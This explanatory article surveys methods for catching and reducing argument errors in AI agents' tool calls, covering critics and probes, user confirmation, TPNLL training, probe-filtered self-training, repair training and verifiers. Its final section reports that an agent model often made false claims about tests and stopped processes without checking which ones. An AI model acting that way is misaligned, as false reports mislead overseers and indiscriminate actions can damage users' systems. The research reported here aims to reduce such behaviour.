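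In the last two rows, a case is a whole run, not a single call. Some of the successful WorkBench runs also began with an underspecified request, so stopping them was not always a mistake. The ranking is therefore rough, but in every row at least three quarters of the alarms are false. If only 1 per cent of calls were wrong, the example's share of real alarms would fall from 19 to about 4 per cent. The critic's 80 per cent would also fall in use if errors were rarer than in its test conversations.

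A second check on the flagged calls would help. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, 41 of the 45 real alarms and 38 of the 190 false ones would remain, so about half of the remaining alarms would be real. Two language models reading the same record probably won't make independent mistakes. A probe combined with an outside check might come closer to independence, but none of these experiments tested that combination.

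### Asking the user

False alarms do little harm if they only trigger another automatic check that takes a few seconds, but much more if each one interrupts the user. At the rates in the example, a user who had to confirm each flagged call would approve about four correct calls for every error, and might well stop reading the requests.

Asking the user works best when only the user has the missing information. The third stage of ProvenanceGuard looks for these cases. If it finds more than one reasonable action, the system can ask the user instead of letting the agent guess. This stage is largely why the method missed only 2.1 per cent of the errors on Agent-SafetyBench. The checkers also stopped, on average, about five of the 34 runs that needed no question, but 34 runs are too few to give a reliable rate of unnecessary stops.

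The same stage should prompt a question when the user writes only "Ana", but it would not catch every message to the wrong Ana. If the user wrote "Ana Lopes", only one action is justified and there is nothing to clarify, so the system has to detect that the agent filled in the wrong contact ID. A request for confirmation could still catch the error if it shows the contact's name, since a user asked to approve a message to contact 1043 would have no reason to object.

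## Training models to use the arguments they are given

Every check on a finished call takes time, and false alarms can annoy the user, so it would be better if models chose the right value in the first place. Developers usually train agents by imitation, recording successful runs and adjusting the model to make each recorded response more likely. The loss is the *negative log-likelihood* (NLL), the average of −log p over the response's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. It falls towards zero as these probabilities approach 1.

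The loss doesn't depend on how the model arrived at its prediction. Suppose a company trains an email agent on runs in which the instruction always names the last sender as the recipient. The model can choose the recipient by reading the instruction or by copying the last sender, and both methods reduce the loss equally. They produce different recipients only when a user asks the agent to write to someone else.

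Liu and colleagues suspect that their own agents learned a shortcut like this. They found that a wider mix of training tasks didn't stop the agents from repeating old actions. Training Qwen3-8B on all three simulations together raised its repetition rate from 7.4 to 11.4 per cent in WebShop and from 0.6 to 7.2 per cent in ALFWorld.

### Scoring one response under two tasks

Their remedy, *Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood* (TPNLL), adds a penalty when the model becomes less sensitive to the task:

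1. Take a recorded response, along with the task and the rest of the context.
2. Replace the task with one of the ten training tasks whose wording is closest to it. Leave everything else unchanged.
3. Compute the NLL of the same response under each task and divide one by the other.
4. Compute this ratio for a frozen copy of the starting model too, and penalise the current model if its ratio is lower.

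```
ratio   = NLL under the replacement task / (NLL under the true task + 0.00001)

penalty = max(0, log(starting ratio) − log(current ratio))

loss    = NLL under the true task + 0.3 × penalty
```

A ratio above 1 means that the response is less likely under the wrong task. The weight of 0.3 is called λ. The following numbers are invented:

| Model | NLL, true task | NLL, replacement | Ratio | Penalty | Loss |
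|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| After training, nearly ignores the task | 0.40 | 0.44 | 1.1 | log(1.5 / 1.1) = 0.31 | 0.49 |
| After training, still uses the task | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.40 |

Plain imitation would give both trained models a loss of 0.40, but TPNLL favours the one that still uses the task. However, TPNLL only preserves the starting model's sensitivity to the task. If the starting model ignored the task in some example, its ratio there would be 1, and a trained model could also ignore the task without a penalty.

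Liu and colleagues compared TPNLL with plain fine-tuning and three other losses. The table shows the percentage of episodes that agents completed successfully on task types or product categories left out of training. The figures are averages over three simulations and three training runs.

| Loss | What it adds to imitation | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Nothing | 42.5 | 47.1 | 36.8 |
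| NLL difference | Rewards a higher NLL under the replacement task | 43.8 | 44.9 | 37.2 |
| Margin | Requires that NLL to be at least 0.5 higher | 45.5 | 43.9 | 39.0 |
| Unlikelihood | Makes the recorded tokens unlikely under the replacement task | 43.5 | 44.8 | 34.8 |
| TPNLL | Keeps the ratio from falling | 47.6 | 52.6 | 40.1 |

TPNLL did best for all three models, while the other losses made Qwen3-14B worse than plain fine-tuning did. A likely reason is that similar tasks share many steps. If one task is to put a kettle on a shelf and the other is to put it on a table, picking up the kettle is right for both. Unlikelihood lowers the probability of that correct action anyway. TPNLL requires little change in this case, because the starting model probably gives the action a similar probability under both tasks.

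For Qwen3-8B, the gain was more reliable in ScienceWorld than in ALFWorld. Success in ScienceWorld rose from 25.4 to 32.3 per cent, with little variation between runs. In ALFWorld it rose from 54.9 to 59.4 per cent, but that gain was about as large as the variation between runs. The ScienceWorld gain also depended on using similar replacement tasks. With random ones, success was 24.7 per cent, no better than plain fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues suggest that the recorded response may already be unlikely under an unrelated task, which leaves little to learn from the comparison. A larger penalty doesn't always help. Raising λ to 0.7 gave the best result in ALFWorld, 61.3 per cent, but lowered the WebShop result to 46.9, just below the 47.3 from plain fine-tuning.

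### Does it reduce argument errors?

Completing more tasks doesn't prove that a model makes fewer argument errors, so Liu and colleagues repeated the test in which they replace the task partway through a run. Qwen3-8B repeated the old action less often after training with TPNLL than after plain fine-tuning. They give exact rates for a version that uses reinforcement learning, which makes the better-rewarded of a model's own responses more likely. This version copies 30 per cent of the responses that scored below average into prompts with a similar task, and makes them less likely there too. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B repeated the old action.

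| Simulation | Before training (%) | Ordinary reinforcement learning (%) | With TPNLL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.4 | 12.6 | 8.6 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| WebShop | 10.0 | 34.8 | 28.4 |

The WebShop row comes closest to measuring misbinding, since only one option changes there. Reinforcement learning does not reliably prevent this error, even though an agent that buys the wrong colour gets a lower reward. During training, the agent's earlier clicks usually match its task, so continuing from them is usually rewarded. TPNLL reduced the error, but the model still kept the old option nearly three times as often as before training. Across the same three simulations, TPNLL raised success on the left-out tasks by 4.1 to 12.7 points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

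The reinforcement learning version may also discourage some correct responses. A response that failed because it bought the red shirt instead of the blue one could be right for a replacement task that asks for red, but the method would still make it less likely.

### Changing one argument at a time

TPNLL's training pairs are whole tasks with similar wording, so they may differ in several arguments or in the operation itself. Researchers have tried a narrower swap in translation. *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation* (2023) describes a method for models that take the target language as a tag. It keeps a sentence and its translation but changes the tag, for example from French to German, then trains the model to make the French words less likely:

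```
loss = − sum over the translation's tokens of log(1 − P(token | wrong tag))
```

*Building Accurate Translation-Tailored LLMs with Language Aware Instruction Tuning* (2024) applies the same idea to written instructions. It pairs a translation with an instruction for a different direction, such as English to Chinese, and combines the unlikelihood loss on these pairs with ordinary training on correct examples.

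Both methods penalise every token of the translation, including tokens that would be right in either language. "Casa" means "house" in both Spanish and Portuguese, so a model shouldn't learn to avoid it when the target language changes from one to the other. Comparing each example with the starting model, as TPNLL does, might reduce this problem.

Nobody appears to have trained an agent by changing only a recipient, file or database in its instruction. One could take a recorded message to contact 1042, change "Ana Lopes" to "Ana Lima" in the instruction and leave the contacts unchanged. Only the contact number in the recorded call would then be wrong. TPNLL averages over the whole response, including the reasoning, so one wrong token among a hundred would contribute little. A model could also satisfy the penalty by naming the right person in its reasoning and then writing the old number.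 Scoring only the tokens of the changed value might therefore work better. The better results with similar replacement tasks make this worth trying.

### Training on calls that a probe accepts

The methods above need correct examples, which are often scarce. A company may have thousands of user requests in its logs but only a few hundred verified calls, because an expert has to write and check each one. A model can answer the other requests itself, but many of its answers will be wrong, and a schema check passes nearly all of the wrong ones. Yu and colleagues use their probe, which predicts whether the next value will be correct, to choose which answers to train on:

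1. Fine-tune the base model on the labelled calls to produce a "seed model".
2. Train a probe on the seed model's internal states, using only the labelled calls.
3. Have the seed model write seven versions of the call for each unlabelled request.
4. Average the probe's scores over the values in each version. Keep the highest-scoring version if it passes a threshold, typically 0.9 or 0.95.
5. Fine-tune the original base model on the labelled calls and the ones kept.

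They compared this with other ways of selecting the model's answers. The table shows the percentage of calls in which every value was right, averaged across five open models and seven benchmarks.

| Training data | Entirely correct calls (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 19.7 |
| Labelled calls | 51.6 |
| Labelled calls and all the model's own answers | 53.9 |
| Labelled calls and the answers the model found most probable | 44.2 |
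| Labelled calls and the answers most versions agreed on | 48.9 |
| Labelled calls and the answers the probe accepted | 59.6 |

Much of the first gain, from 19.7 to 51.6 per cent, comes from learning the format, because the base models often couldn't produce a readable call. The probe adds another 8.0 points and helped in all 35 combinations of model and benchmark. About 2 of those points can be gained without any filter. Two of the alternatives look especially poor because some of their runs collapsed. For instance, selecting by probability cut Qwen3-14B's score on one benchmark from 77.0 to 7.1 per cent. Most of the results come from a single training run.

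The benchmarks supply the function, so these scores measure arguments separately from the choice of tool, but they don't separate misbinding from mistakes in calculation and format. The filter averages scores over the whole call, so it can miss a single misbound argument. A call with nine values scored at 1.0 and a recipient scored at 0.1 averages 0.91, which passes a threshold of 0.9. Requiring every value to pass the threshold would reject this call but would also discard more good calls.

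The training itself is still imitation, so it doesn't ensure that a value changes when the instruction does.

After training, the same probe can choose among several calls, which Yu and colleagues call *reranking*. Reranking added an average of 4.6 points on ParamBench and ComplexFuncBench, the two benchmarks with the most deeply nested arguments. The model writes one call in the usual way and 12 sampled alternatives. The system can then submit the highest-scoring call, assemble one from the highest-scoring value for each field, or drop fields that look unnecessary. Assembling a call suits weak models because they rarely get everything right in one attempt. After probe-filtered training, it worked best to keep the model's first call unless there was clear evidence against it. The gain on ParamBench varied from 3.4 to 10.2 points across versions of Qwen3-8B that differed only in random seed.

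With both methods, Qwen3-8B beat four frontier models on three of the seven benchmarks. But the frontier models saw only three examples of each format, while Qwen3-8B had trained on hundreds. GPT-5.4 was still ahead on ParamBench, with 41.3 per cent to Qwen3-8B's 33.1.

### Repairing a call after an error message

A model can also learn from calls that fail. In *Failure makes the agent stronger*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) took correct conversations and broke one call in each, using four kinds of error. One kind kept the function name but replaced the arguments with values of the wrong type, numbers out of range, empty strings or unknown fields. The other three were calling tools in the wrong order, repeating a call and leaving one out. A language model then wrote the error message that the tool might return. The researchers trained three small models by reinforcement learning to diagnose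 the mistake and write a corrected call.

The reward has two factors:

```
reward = (weighted average of: similarity of the diagnosis to the reference,
                               1 if the calls match exactly, otherwise 0,
                               similarity of the final message)
         × (a factor that falls if parts are missing or unnecessary)
```

If the result is close to zero, the model instead gets partial credit for general similarity to the reference, so that it still has a reward to learn from early in training. The calls match only if every function name and argument is identical.

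| Model | Broken calls repaired on the first try (%) | Berkeley conversations entirely right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 → 4.7 | 5.12 → 7.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.4 → 9.3 | 11.00 → 14.88 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.6 → 14.9 | 16.25 → 20.75 |

The models still failed to repair most calls on the first try. Su and colleagues don't report argument errors separately, so the gains could come mainly from the other three kinds of error. They report that Qwen2.5-7B improved from 9.0 to 13.5 per cent on Berkeley conversations with a missing value, but those conversations test what a model does when the user hasn't supplied a value, not whether it links a supplied value to the right slot.

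The larger limitation is that every training example includes an error message. If an agent writes to contact 1043 instead of 1042, the software reports success, and nothing in the result indicates a mistake. Training for that case would require inserting a valid but wrong value, returning a normal result, and rewarding the agent for detecting that the value doesn't match the instruction.

### Verifiers trained on the wrong object

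A robot that fetches the wrong object may get no error message either. In *Think Twice, Act Once*, Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier for simulated household robots to catch such mistakes before they happen. They started with successful runs and had OpenAI's o3 write a failed version of each, in which the robot might fetch an apple instead of a banana, put something on the sofa instead of the bed, or try to pick up an object before finding it. o3 also explained why each action was right or wrong. This method keeps the task and changes the action, whereas TPNLL does the reverse.

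The verifier is a 3-billion-parameter model trained to imitate o3's judgements, so the training involves no reward and leaves the agent unchanged. At each step the agent proposes 16 actions, the verifier judges each one five times, and the robot carries out the action with the best average. This takes 96 model calls instead of one, but running them in parallel increases the delay only from 3 seconds to 8.

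Average success rose from 65 to 71 per cent on the LangR benchmark and from 44 to 49 per cent on the EB-ALFRED benchmark. Using an untrained copy of the same model as the verifier gave no improvement, so sampling more actions doesn't explain the gain. The trained verifier also raised the success rate of a 72-billion-parameter model from 30 to 38 per cent, although that model was not used to train the verifier.

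In one case, the agent had to move a "sports object" and proposed picking up a sponge, which the verifier rejected. In another, the agent was told to put a book on the "large comfortable lounging spot" and looked for an armchair. The verifier objected that the phrase meant the sofa. The phrase could describe either, so the verifier may have learned the benchmark's conventions instead of a better way to match objects to instructions.

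Singhi and colleagues don't report how often the robot chose the wrong object before and after training. Their results by category suggest that most of the gain came from something other than better object choice. On LangR, success rose from 64 to 82 per cent when the robot had to rearrange several things, but only from 59 to 62 per cent when instructions used referring expressions, which identify an object by describing it. On EB-ALFRED, success fell from 48 to 41 per cent on tasks that depend on an object's appearance.

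### Training against a model's own frequent errors

Inserted errors may not resemble the ones a model makes on its own. *MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) first looked for the errors that Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, made while solving tasks by running commands on a computer. Across 2,017 training environments, a stronger model flagged 12,746 wrong steps, and Claude Opus 5 grouped them into recurring habits. Eight habits, such as making false claims about tests, accounted for 52.1 per cent of the wrong steps.

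Training then restarts the model just before one of these errors. A run earns a reward only if the final result passes the task's tests and a judge finds that the model avoided that error in its next five steps. A reward based on the tests alone would encourage careless actions that sometimes succeed, such as guessing which process to stop.

The model made false claims about tests in 26.7 per cent of samples before training and 8.1 per cent afterwards, according to the judge used in training. A different judge found a similar drop, from 29.8 to 11.7 per cent. On a benchmark of 100 command-line tasks, the model scored 51.8 per cent after this training and 43.4 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same number of environments. These results come from one model and one training run per method.

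Of the eight habits, stopping processes without checking what they are is the closest to a wrong argument. It accounted for 4.7 per cent of the wrong steps. In one example, the agent needed a network port that an unknown process was using, and it stopped every program named `redis-server` or `python3` instead of finding out which process was using the port. Tian and colleagues included this habit in the training but didn't measure it afterwards. They measured only the four habits for which they had enough starting points that they could reproduce exactly.

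Other argument errors fall outside the training. In one task, the agent extracted the wrong field from each line of a file, taking the names of measurements instead of their values. Tian and colleagues leave out errors like this because each depends on a detail of one environment, and correcting it is unlikely to help elsewhere. Messages to the wrong Ana and commands sent to the wrong database could look just as unrelated. This method could train against them only if the model that groups the errors recognised a common habit, such as not comparing a value with the instruction before using it.
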